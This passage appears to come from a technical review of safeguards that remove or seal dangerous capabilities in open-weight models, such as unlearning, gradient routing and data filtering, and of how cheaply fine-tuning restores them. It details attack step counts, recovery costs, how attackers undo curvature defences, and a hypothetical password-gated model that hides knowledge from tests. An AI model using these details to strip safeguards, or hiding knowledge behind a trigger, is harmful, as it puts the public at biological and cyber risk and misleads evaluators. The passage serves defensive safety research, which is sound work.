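A loss of 10 to 12 points would make most developers hesitate to release a model. In return, the model withstood nearly all of the 28 attacks the team tried, but not the two that used a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute.

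*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) pursues the same goal by a different mechanism. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning barely moves a weight when the slope of the loss is close to zero. Many models contain gates, small units whose output stays near zero when their input, u, is very negative. The slope of the output is also near zero in that range, so fine-tuning barely changes the weights that determine u.

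The developer first trains a disposable copy briefly on the forget domain and notes which gates become more active. It then throws the copy away, returns to the original model, and trains it with this loss:

L = L_suppress + λ₁ · L_seal + λ₂ · L_retain

L_seal = average of max(0, u − τ)² over the chosen gates

τ is a negative threshold. A gate above it adds to the loss and gets pushed down, while a gate below it adds nothing. The other two terms suppress dangerous answers and preserve ordinary ones.

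The researchers tested this on WMDP and on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. Because they invented these authors, they could be sure a model had never encountered them, and could test whether sealing stopped it from learning about them. Blocking learning goes further than the other methods, since a model that never learned something may still be able to learn it. The nuclear waste analogy doesn't extend to this case, because glass in a repository does not acquire new plutonium.

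On WMDP, the method does well but barely better than its rivals. After fine-tuning, the sealed model scored 34.1 per cent on biology, compared with 65.4 per cent for an undefended model and 34.8 per cent for RMU. On cybersecurity, it scored 30.2 per cent, compared with 31.1 per cent for the best rival. All the models in this comparison kept at least 95 per cent of their original usefulness.

On TOFU, gradient sealing came first or second in 34 of 36 comparisons, but this meant little for the largest model, a Qwen model with nine billion parameters. The team gave the attacker different facts from the developer's, about the same authors, and measured how much of each answer the model could reproduce partway through the attack. The figure was 92.9 per cent with sealing and 90.9 per cent without any defence. Sealing helped that model only when the developer had trained against the attacker's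 own data, which a real developer wouldn't have. The sealing was also only partial. In a smaller Qwen model, the average slope at the chosen gates fell by about 24 per cent on the developer's dangerous text and by 11 per cent on ordinary text.

TAR and gradient sealing come closest to bonding waste into glass, where water has to break down the glass to free the waste atoms. In the gradient-sealing experiments, an attack counts as successful only if the model is still useful afterwards. A perfect method of this kind would force attackers to wreck the model to recover the capability. That would be better protection than glass gives against a thief, because a thief has no use for the glass, while someone designing a pathogen needs the rest of the model to work. Current methods are far from this ideal, and experiments so far show only partial resistance to particular attacks.

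These methods also make the test for hidden knowledge less reliable. Deeb and Roger's test uses fine-tuning to recover hidden facts, so a model that resists fine-tuning could pass while still containing all of them. One comment under Roger's post describes a hypothetical model that answers dangerous questions only when the prompt contains a secret password. If that model also resisted fine-tuning, the test would wrongly indicate that the knowledge was gone.

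### Moving to fresh weights

Since old weights tend to keep traces of what they held, a developer can leave them behind. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A usual loss is:

L = E[KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's next-word probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher has unlearned a subject so well that its outputs contain no information about it, a student that starts from random weights has nothing to learn the subject from.

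*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes a variant called UNDO that uses less compute. The developer makes the model unlearn the subject by an ordinary method, damages a copy of the resulting model by adding random noise to its weights, and then repairs the copy by distilling the unlearned model into it. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer. The developer has to label only about 0.01 per cent of the training data, because the unlearned model's outputs provide the rest of the training signal.

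Distillation is meant to put the new weights in the never-learned condition. It takes much more computation than fine-tuning, although a company that already planned to distil a smaller model would need little extra. The retain domain suffers if the repair stops early, as in the team's WMDP experiment, where the student had trouble regaining its general ability. The method also depends on the first step, because a teacher whose outputs still reveal some of the knowledge will pass it on to the student.

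The nearest nuclear practice is the separation step that comes before Hanford makes its low-activity glass.

### Weights made to be deleted

Gradient routing plans for the deletion from the start. During the original training, the developer steers what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a few chosen weights, and deletes them before release. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the idea as a way of controlling which parts of a model learn from which data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, which treats each batch of text according to its label:

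- For text labelled dangerous, the whole model makes the prediction, but the training program sets the slopes for all the ordinary weights to zero. Only the chosen weights change.
- For text labelled safe, the program switches the chosen weights off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
- For text with no label, training proceeds normally.

At the end, the developer sets the chosen weights to zero.

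No developer can label everything correctly, so it matters how the method handles unlabelled text. Once the chosen weights have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those same weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They left 144 million tokens (short pieces of text) of Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish.

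In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The chosen weights were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in each block of the model. The model's general knowledge suffered about as much as if 5 or 6 per cent of the training computation had been wasted. Reteaching it biology was roughly as hard as teaching a model whose training data had been filtered to remove biology and neighbouring subjects. They judged these results by the model's loss on biology text, because models this small do too badly on WMDP for the scores to be informative.

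Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put each dangerous subject in a module of its own. Every layer has a large core and several small modules, and its output is the sum of the parts that are switched on:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

E₁ is the core, Eᵢ is a module, and mᵢ is 1 or 0. The team trained a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a specialised body of code. Because each of the four modules can be kept or removed, one training run gives sixteen models. A company could serve the virology module to approved laboratories and delete it from the public release.

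The modular model did nearly as well on general text as an ordinary one. Its advantage over data filtering appeared when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. They measured how much of each removed subject remained by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to do equally well on that subject. The share was 60 per cent for the modular model and 85 per cent for filtering. These figures look high because much of what helps a model predict virology text is knowledge of English.

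Gradient routing aims to remove a subject and leave only weights that never learned it. The modular model achieves this only approximately. In the 800-million-parameter version, about half of the batches on dangerous subjects also changed the core, which improves performance on the retained subjects but weakens the separation. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training, such as instruction training, would blur the boundary.

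The arrangement resembles the can-in-canister design, in which the American red team thought the cans were too easy to remove. In a model, easy removal is an advantage, because the developer removes the part containing the dangerous capability before release.

### Leaving the subject out

Filtering the pretraining data is the simplest way to keep a model from ever learning a capability, and it corresponds to never making the nuclear waste. A classifier, usually a small model, flags the training text to leave out. The main drawbacks come from the classifier's mistakes.

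Filtering by document throws away a whole page because of one passage. Shilov and colleagues cite the biology classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built for *Deep Ignorance*. The classifier could catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous, and a developer using it would lose over 8 per cent of the training data.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. In the gentler version, called loss masking, the model still reads the forbidden tokens but learns nothing from predicting them:

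L = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 if the classifier has marked it and 1 otherwise. In the stricter version, a blank placeholder also replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject to preserve. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering out individual tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering out whole documents. The largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, while losing a little knowledge of biology and nothing measurable in other sciences. An unfiltered model needed only one seven-thousandth of the training computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained with the stricter version of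 token filtering, and about one-thirtieth to match a model trained with document filtering.

The filtered models could still recognise medical text, although they couldn't use it, so they could be trained to refuse medical questions. The strictly filtered model learned to do this better than an unfiltered one, but it couldn't reliably tell one branch of medicine from another.

Small amounts of text that a filter misses can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English pages containing a few scraps of French, and researchers could still get some basic French out of it. A classifier also detects text about a subject, which isn't quite the same as text that helps a model learn it. Filtering has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so a developer who finds a gap later may have to start training again.

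### Can anyone separate dangerous knowledge from the rest?

Critics doubt that a capability can be removed cleanly after training, because subjects share weights and much dangerous knowledge is also useful. Suppose that facts A and B together imply C, and a developer wants a model without C. Deleting A or B removes harmless knowledge, and weakening the model's ability to reason ruins the model. Teaching it to reason normally about everything except A and B would produce a very odd pattern of behaviour, which a little fine-tuning could probably undo. The better a model reasons, the more missing knowledge it can rebuild from the facts it still has.

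Some developers of these methods partly agree. *The WMDP Benchmark* includes chemistry questions, but its researchers did not try to make models unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. Roland and colleagues write that where a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a desirable one, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method", which includes filtering and routing.

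Roger answers that a model doesn't have to lose everything related to a subject. Some information is very hard to work out from first principles, and his main example is virology, which depends on many experimental results. He also thinks removal can work for skills, because most skills depend on knowledge. A model that had never seen Python's syntax could not write Python, however well it reasoned. Roger points out that if a model could rediscover some knowledge with effort, it would need a long chain of written reasoning, which a monitor could read. This safeguard doesn't work for open weights, because nobody is monitoring them.

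The experiments support Roger's position for subjects with fairly clear boundaries. Medicine and biology overlap about as much as any two subjects, and Rathi and Radford separated them with little loss. Both they and Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow, at least up to five billion parameters. If larger models were working out the missing subject from the remaining data, the gap should have narrowed. But these models are tiny by current standards and can't reason at length, so the critics' argument about reasoning hasn't been properly tested.

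Cybersecurity is a harder case. Roger concedes that removal cannot help when the permitted and forbidden uses need the same knowledge. His example is a developer who wants a model to help students in hacking competitions but not criminals. The students and criminals differ only in their intent, which no change to the weights can remove. He also accepts that a model can relearn a missing subject from documents a user gives it, without any fine-tuning.

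## How much fine-tuning brings the capability back?

Unlearned models regain a removed capability after a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. Filtered models take longer, but published figures for one of them range from 126 steps to more than 10,000. Restoring a filtered capability in protein models costs less than $80 in computer time, even at the largest size tested.

Each fine-tuning step updates the weights using one batch of examples. Step counts are hard to compare across studies, because one study's batch may be a handful of exam questions and another's may be 30,000 tokens of scientific text.

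Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned nine unlearned models and one filtered model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured what it takes to recover a capability in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The table shows both sets of results alongside those from two studies of filtered language models. For Rosati and colleagues, it shows the setting that recovered the capability fastest.

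| Study | Model and safeguard | Target | Largest budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosati and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), no safeguard | Over 60% on WMDP biology | 510 steps | 10 steps |
| Rosati and colleagues | Llama (8 billion), nine unlearning methods | Over 60% on WMDP biology | 510 steps | 20 to 66 steps |
| Rosati and colleagues | Deep Ignorance (6.9 billion), filtered | Over 60% on WMDP biology | 510 steps | 126 steps |
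| O'Brien and colleagues | Deep Ignorance (6.9 billion), filtered | Knowledge on WMDP questions that are hard to guess | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Still resisting at the end |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters, medicine filtered out | Matching an unfiltered model on medical text | Until it matched | 1.5 to 13 times the tokens that undo RMU |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein model (3 billion), viral proteins filtered out | Matching an unfiltered model on viral proteins | 5,000 steps, 1.3 billion tokens | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, or $47 to $79 |

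### Unlearned models

Rosati and colleagues used models that other research groups had trained and released, so errors in reimplementing those groups' methods cannot explain their results. They fine-tuned each model on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested it on 255 others. A run ended when the model exceeded 60 per cent accuracy, when its performance on ordinary text had badly deteriorated, or after 510 steps, which is three passes through the training questions.

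At the fastest setting, the RMU model passed 60 per cent after an average of 23 steps. TAR, which its developers had trained to withstand fine-tuning, took 66 steps. By then the models had been trained on somewhere between 120 and 400 questions.

At the slowest setting, seven of the nine models were still below 60 per cent after 510 steps, and TAR had reached only 30.7 per cent, a couple of points above where it started. Only the size of each update had changed, and anyone who fine-tunes a model has to choose that size. A tester who chose the slowest setting would have reported that TAR withstood the fine-tuning.

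The same thing happened with refusals. RepNoise is a defence meant to stop fine-tuning from making a model comply with harmful requests. At the slowest fine-tuning setting, under 10 per cent of the defended model's answers were harmful after about 2,600 steps. At the fastest, the share passed 60 per cent after 63 steps, compared with 40 steps for a Llama model without the defence.

This is why older claims that an unlearned model resists hundreds or thousands of steps are now weak evidence. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies that tried to fine-tune dangerous biology back into models of at least a billion parameters. The longest runs in those studies ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and TAR's developers went up to 500. When a long run fails at a poor setting, the failure mostly reflects the setting, not the model's resistance. Developers who want to report how much fine-tuning recovery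 takes should use the known successful attack that needed the least, much as cautious repository planners use the forward rate for glass.

In the row for the model with no safeguard, Llama began at 48.2 per cent and passed 60 per cent after ten steps of training on a total of 60 questions. It cannot have learned much biology from so few. More likely it learned the test's format, and the biology was already in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues got 72.4 per cent from the same model on the full set of WMDP biology questions, without any fine-tuning. So scores of 60 per cent from two laboratories may reflect quite different amounts of knowledge, and some of the "recovery" in the unlearned models is probably just practice at the test. The unlearned models needed two to seven times as many steps as the untouched model to pass 60 per cent.

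Fine-tuning can also undo unlearning by accident. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's representations of dangerous text somewhat as RMU does, and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The protection quickly stopped working. The articles could not have taught the models virology, so the models must have retained that knowledge all along. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores unchanged, which is good evidence that filtering keeps the knowledge out of a model. This matters for honest users too, because a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents does not want to restore a dangerous ability by accident.

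### Two answers for Deep Ignorance

The Deep Ignorance models are harder to assess because two teams reported conflicting results. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about biological threats, over 10,000 steps, and reported that the models still resisted recovery of the capability. Rosati and colleagues raised the score of the version with the stronger filter from 40.8 per cent to 61.8 per cent in 126 steps. Both teams tested the filter that discards any document containing two or more terms from a list, so the discrepancy must come from how they trained and scored the model.

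The two teams trained the model on different material. O'Brien and colleagues used research papers, so the model had to pick up facts that may or may not appear in the test. Rosati and colleagues used WMDP's own questions. They held 255 back, but the rest came from the same question writers and covered the same topics, and Deeb and Roger had already noticed that some WMDP questions overlap. After 126 steps, the model had read about 760 questions, less than one pass through the set.

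The two studies also scored the capability differently. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer earns 46 per cent on WMDP biology. When they gave three other models the answer options without the questions, all three picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions, so they kept only the other 868 as a harder test. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the other options. Rosati and colleagues drew their questions from the full set, which includes the guessable ones.

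How much could guessing account for? The strongly filtered model originally got 34.7 per cent of the 868 harder questions right. Suppose that fine-tuning taught it to spot the right answer to every one of the 405 guessable questions and taught it nothing else. Its score on the full set would be:

(405 + 0.347 × 868) / 1,273 ≈ 55.5 per cent

That is most of the way to 60, but to reach it the model would also have to improve from 34.7 to about 41 per cent on the harder questions, or find clues that the screening missed. The unfiltered model scores 43.2 per cent on the harder questions.

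Some evidence suggests that test technique doesn't explain the whole gap. O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model nearly 99,000 general multiple-choice examples, after removing any with relevant biology, and its score on the harder questions rose by only two points. But these examples came from a different exam, so practice on them would not teach a model the habits of WMDP's writers.

The 60 per cent target is higher than recovery requires. The unfiltered version of Deep Ignorance scores only 52.8 per cent on the full set, because its developers stopped training it once it passed 50. The filtered model reached the target in 126 steps, which makes the filter look worse, but the high target also makes it less likely that the score measures recovery at all.

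The 126-step result comes from one setting. At the next fastest setting, the filtered model had reached only 47.6 per cent after all 510 steps, while every unlearned model passed 60 per cent within about 70 steps.

Both results are probably sound. Anyone can fine-tune a filtered model to do well on WMDP in about an hour, but training it on hundreds of millions of tokens of biology text does not quickly give it the knowledge that the harder questions test. Someone who wanted help with a pathogen would need that knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues' test is closer to the real concern. Their result is still only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, as they acknowledge, because a better attack may exist. Scoring Rosati and colleagues' fine-tuned model on the 868 harder questions would take little effort and would settle much of the disagreement.

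### What "7,000-fold" measures

The largest figure in this literature is the 7,000-fold slowdown that Rathi and Radford achieved by removing medical tokens from the training data of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. It compares the original training of filtered and unfiltered models, so it describes how much medical knowledge the model lacks at release.

Rathi and Radford separately tested how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the missing medical knowledge. An attacker starts with a finished model that has already learned English, chemistry and a good deal of biology, and only has to add the medicine. The researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, using whichever setting got it there fastest. They then compared the amount of fine-tuning with that needed to undo RMU.

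| Filtering method | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| Whole documents | 1.5 times |
| Tokens, by loss masking | 3 times |
| Tokens, by removal | 13 times |

In the summary of their results, they put the advantage at about ten times, which is well worth having but much less than 7,000. The RMU model began with by far the worst predictions of medical text, so a developer who ranked the safeguards by their scores at release would have put RMU first. But it then recovered most of the loss almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually.

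Deep Ignorance, which filtered whole documents, put the advantage of filtering over methods applied after training at more than ten times. Rathi and Radford also tested whole-document filtering and found an advantage of only 1.5 times. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, the filtered model lasted two to six times as long as the unlearned ones. The studies differ in subject, model size and target, and their filters weren't equally strict. Deep Ignorance's stronger filter was tuned to miss very little, which meant many false alarms, whereas Rathi and Radford balanced the two kinds of error. Still, a developer who plans to filter by document should not count on a tenfold gain.

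### Pricing recovery in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues ran the cleanest of these experiments because they trained a filtered and an unfiltered model at each size and could define recovery exactly. Their models follow the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns by predicting amino acids hidden during training. Developers of biological models often publish the weights, and some already leave viruses out of the training data as a safeguard.

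The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and any close relatives, which made up 4.8 per cent of the sequences. Performance on other proteins hardly changed.

The filter worked better on larger models. In one of the team's tests, models rank mutations by their effect on a protein. Between the smallest size and the largest, unfiltered models improved on viral proteins by 0.196 (a perfect ranking scores 1), while filtered models, which were trained without viral data, improved by 0.071, or 36 per cent as much. On non-viral proteins, filtered models improved 99 per cent as much as unfiltered ones. A single virus family accounted for most of the damage, though, so the filter worked less broadly than the term "viral proteins" implies.

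The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral sequences that the filter had removed, and compared them with their unfiltered counterparts every few hundred steps. Recovery took the most compute in the 3-billion-parameter model, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The range is wide because the team checked this model only four times.

To turn this into money, Maiwald and colleagues assumed an H100, a common data-centre chip that can perform 989 × 10¹² operations a second at its peak, and supposed that fine-tuning would achieve 34 per cent of the peak. In an hour, one chip then performs:

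989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 3,600 ≈ 1.21 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1.21 exaFLOPs

Dividing 14 and 24 by 1.21 gives about 12 and 20 hours. At $4 an hour, the published range is $47 to $79.

The cost of the original training puts this in proportion. A standard estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token. The model had 3 billion parameters and read about 315 billion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (315 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, or 5,670 exaFLOPs

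Recovery took between 0.25 and 0.42 per cent of the computation used to train the model. At the same prices, the training would have cost about $19,000. The filter would have had to make recovery more than 200 times as expensive to pass a test like the IAEA's for nuclear waste, which compares recovery with production from scratch.

The recovery also seems to have been thorough. The team then trained the recovered model, the unfiltered model and a filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations. On viral proteins it had not seen, the recovered model came within 0.001 of the unfiltered one, while the filtered model was 0.063 worse. The recovery slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins, by about a tenth as much as it improved performance on viral proteins.

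Even training a filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, closed 63 per cent of its original gap on viral ones. The unfiltered model also gained from this training, so a gap between the two remained. In Deep Ignorance, training on Wikipedia articles made no difference, but those articles are much less similar to virology than measurements of one kind of protein are to measurements of another.

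### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

Recovering the capability clearly takes more computation in larger protein models. The table shows how much computation models with the strictest filter needed to match their unfiltered counterparts at predicting viral proteins. The last column divides that amount by the training computation, calculated as above.

| Parameters | Recovery (exaFLOPs) | Share of training computation |
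|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 0.06% |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.16% |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.33 to 0.37% |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 0.25 to 0.42% |

Part of the increase comes from larger models needing more computation to process each token. Measuring recovery as a share of training computation corrects for this. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the share of training tokens needed for recovery grows with model size. They had expected it to shrink, because larger models learn faster from each step. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind.

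Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share. Maiwald and colleagues note the conflict, but the two studies calculated the share differently. Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same 315 billion tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, as developers normally do when they want the best model for a given budget. If a model is 30 times as large as another, is trained on 30 times as much text, and needs ten times as many tokens to recover the capability, its share is two-thirds smaller, even though an attacker has to pay far more. Both teams could therefore be right about their own models, and recovery could be more expensive for larger models in both cases.

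In the protein models, the share rises clearly up to 650 million parameters. It could have risen, stayed level or fallen between 650 million and 3 billion, because the range for 3 billion includes the whole range for 650 million. The team trained only one model of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could also matter.

Extrapolating from 3 billion parameters to the largest open models is uncertain, but as a rough illustration, if the share stayed at 0.4 per cent, restoring a filtered subject to a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $400,000. That would deter a lone amateur but hardly trouble a government. If the share fell as models grew, as Rathi and Radford's results suggest it does for models trained in the usual way, the price would be lower. Unlearning has worse prospects, because in their experiments the share needed to undo RMU fell faster with size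 than the share needed to undo any of the filters.

An attacker doesn't have to use the largest model either. The cheapest target is the smallest model that is good enough for the purpose.

### What the figures leave out

All these figures assume that the attacker already has the right data. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that data may be the main obstacle. The WMDP questions and accompanying text collections cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that a good fine-tuning dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require significant expert help. WMDP deliberately avoids the most dangerous material, so truly hazardous data might be harder to assemble. They also say that nobody understands very well how the effort put into such data relates to the effectiveness of fine-tuning on it.

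Computation costs very little by comparison. Maiwald and colleagues price O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack at about $50. The six-operations rule gives a similar estimate, since training 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs, or about ten hours on one chip. Maiwald and colleagues describe the $50 as the price of reversing the safeguard, but the attack it paid for failed, as O'Brien and colleagues reported that the model was still resistant when they stopped.

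A larger attack might have succeeded. The 305 million tokens were about 0.06 per cent of the 550 billion on which the model had trained. If Deep Ignorance needed the same share of its training tokens as the largest protein model, recovery would take 1.4 to 2.3 billion tokens. That is several times more than anyone gave it in these experiments, but it would still cost only a few hundred dollars. The two kinds of model are too different for this to be a prediction, but it does show that a model could resist 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and the capability could still be cheap to recover, if the attacker could find enough suitable text.

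Protein data is easy to find because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues did not count data collection in their estimate. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, the models mostly lost ability on those families and kept it on the others. A model apparently needs sequences from a family to become good at predicting it, which makes controlling the data look more promising than controlling the weights. Restricting access to the data for a few dangerous families could help if those data were not already public.

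The published figures also leave out skill. They cover successful runs by specialists and exclude the time spent getting the software to work. Some would-be attackers cannot fine-tune a language model at all, but requiring more steps does little to raise the skill needed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and expertise to run several thousand. Having to search for a good setting also adds little difficulty, since running all five of Rosati and colleagues' settings to the end would take 2,550 steps.

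Some attackers could skip fine-tuning and give the model relevant documents instead. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models did well because they could use information in the abstract that they had never learned. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but combining the documents with fine-tuning defeated every defence the team tested. They add that a person who can find the right document may not need the model's help to read it. This argument is reasonable for a single abstract but weaker for a task that draws on hundreds of papers.

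## Can any property measured at release guarantee slow recovery?

Nobody has yet found a property of a released model that guarantees slow recovery. For glass, composition comes close to guaranteeing slow dissolution. It controls how fast the glass dissolves through a mechanism described by the rate law, so the Savannah River plant can accept a batch based on its recipe. AI developers know only how long particular attacks have taken, and someone may find a better attack at any time. Researchers have therefore looked for a property of the weights that would rule out fast recovery by any attack.

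### Recovery time and certificates

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, set out what such a guarantee would have to be. Recovery time is the first step at which the model's loss on the target data falls to a chosen threshold:

τ(θ, A) = min { t : L(θₜ) ≤ ε }

- θ is the set of released weights, and θₜ is the set after t steps of fine-tuning.
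- A is the attack, which includes the training method and the size of its steps.
- L is the loss on the target data, averaged over any random choices in the attack, and ε is the threshold.

A certificate is a lower bound on recovery time that holds for every attack in a stated family:

B(γ(θ)) ≤ τ(θ, A) for every A in the family

Here γ(θ) is a quantity the developer can measure at release, and B converts that measurement into a number of steps. The same rule has to work for every model in the class it covers.

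Suppose a developer certifies that recovering a capability takes at least 10,000 steps of fine-tuning by any form of gradient descent, the procedure that moves each weight down the slope of the loss. A single gradient-descent attack that succeeds in 9,000 steps would refute the certificate, but no number of failed attacks can establish it. A certificate that covers only one attack at one setting is fairly easy to get and of very little use. The same is true of a certificate of one step, since any model that starts above the threshold needs at least one.

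The definition counts only training steps. If an attacker prepares the weights before training begins, a certificate about money or computation would have to count the preparation too.

### How curvature limits the speed of training

Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a weight moves, and it limits how large a training step can be. Take a loss of ½·h·w², which is lowest at w = 0 and has curvature h. The slope is h·w, so a step of size η gives:

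w(new) = (1 − η·h) · w(old)

If η·h is more than 2, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away than it started.

This is no obstacle with only one weight, because a step size of 1/h reaches the minimum in one step. It becomes an obstacle when weights with different curvatures share a step size. If the curvature is 100 for one weight and 1 for another, the step size has to stay below 0.02. At 0.01, the first weight reaches its minimum in one step, but the second covers only 1 per cent of its remaining distance per step and takes 459 steps to get 99 per cent of the way. If both curvatures were 1, a step size of 1 would bring both weights to their minimum in one step.

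In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, the February 2026 paper that supplied the step counts for unlearned models, Rosati and colleagues use a standard bound for the best training method that relies on slopes alone:

k ≥ √(2·C·d² / ε) − 1

- k is a number of steps that is enough to bring the loss within ε of its minimum.
- C is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss.
- d is the distance between the released weights and the weights at the minimum.

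With d = 1 and ε = 0.01, 14 steps are enough when C is 1, and 141 when C is 100. The formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl, which is not generally true of language models. A bound for plain gradient descent doesn't need that assumption, but it guarantees only reaching a point where the loss is nearly flat. This bound grows with the square of C, so multiplying the curvature by 100 multiplies the number of steps by 10,000.

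A defender could try to increase the curvature C or the distance d, or leave the model in a trap that training can't escape. The team thinks traps are too rare and too hard to find. Increasing the distance wouldn't help much either, because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. The remaining option is to increase the curvature.

Unfortunately, the bound points the wrong way for a certificate. It gives a number of steps that is enough, and a particular attack may need far fewer. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, run into the same difficulty. Their measure of delay adds up how far the loss is above its minimum at each step of fine-tuning. For gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, they prove that:

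0 ≤ delay ≤ (λ₁ / λ_d) · (L(θ) − L_min)

λ₁ and λ_d are the greatest and least curvatures at the released weights, so their ratio was 100 in the example with two weights. L_min is the lowest loss that training can reach. A developer can raise the upper limit by making the ratio larger, but the proven lower limit is still zero.

### The price of undoing a slowdown

Rosati and colleagues proved that adding curvature slows ordinary fine-tuning, and they also tested it. Their method adds curvature before release while leaving the model's outputs essentially unchanged. They applied it to an unlearned Llama model with eight billion parameters. When the defence was strong enough, every fine-tuning run, at all five settings they tried, wrecked the model before its WMDP biology score reached 60 per cent. The defence changed scores on general benchmarks by no more than a point. Three training methods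 designed to cope with curvature also failed against it, although one failed only after the team strengthened the defence.

The same paper proves that an attacker who understands the defence can restore the original speed, with overhead that is linear in the size of the model. In a test on a small model with 360 million parameters that had learned to refuse harmful requests, the attacker needed a model about four times as large to undo the defence. Making the defence 100 times as strong increased the attacker's burden by a much smaller factor. The attacker then needed a model about ten times as large, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

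Maiwald and colleagues calculated costs of about $80 for protein models, so a tenfold increase, to about $800, wouldn't protect much.

The proof shows that, under assumptions most standard networks roughly meet, a defence can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices, and that an attacker can undo any defence that does so. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods can make accidents less likely, such as an honest user removing a safeguard by fine-tuning, but cannot secure a model against a capable adversary. The method they tested also blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind that is one of the main reasons to publish weights.

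### The same information, different recovery times

Another candidate is the amount of information that the weights still hold. Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal requires zero mutual information between the weights and the removed facts. In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues prove that meeting this definition doesn't guarantee slow recovery, even though an attacker would have to put all the removed facts back.

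One of their examples is a model with a single weight, θ, which is also its answer to every question. It trains on 100 items, one per step. The dangerous item has a label, Y, that is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the other 99 items have the label 0. The loss on an item with label y is ½(θ − y)², and θ starts at 0.

Suppose the training rate is 0.5, so that each step moves θ halfway towards the current label. If the dangerous item comes last, θ ends at half of Y. If it comes first, θ moves to half of Y and then halves again at each of the next 99 steps, ending at 0.5¹⁰⁰ · Y, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹ times Y. This is far too small to affect the model's answers, but the label can still be read from its sign. In both cases the weight holds exactly one bit of information about the item.

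Now an attacker fine-tunes the model on the dangerous item at a rate of 0.1, until the loss is no more than 0.01. Each step leaves 0.9 of the distance to Y, and therefore 0.81 of the loss. The number of steps is the following figure, rounded up:

ln(starting loss / 0.01) / −ln(0.81)

For an item that came last, the starting loss is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, and the formula gives 11.99, or 12 steps. For an item that came first, the starting loss is almost exactly 0.5, and the formula gives 18.6, or 19 steps. The table adds two cases calculated the same way.

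| When the model saw the item | Information held | Starting loss | Steps to recover |
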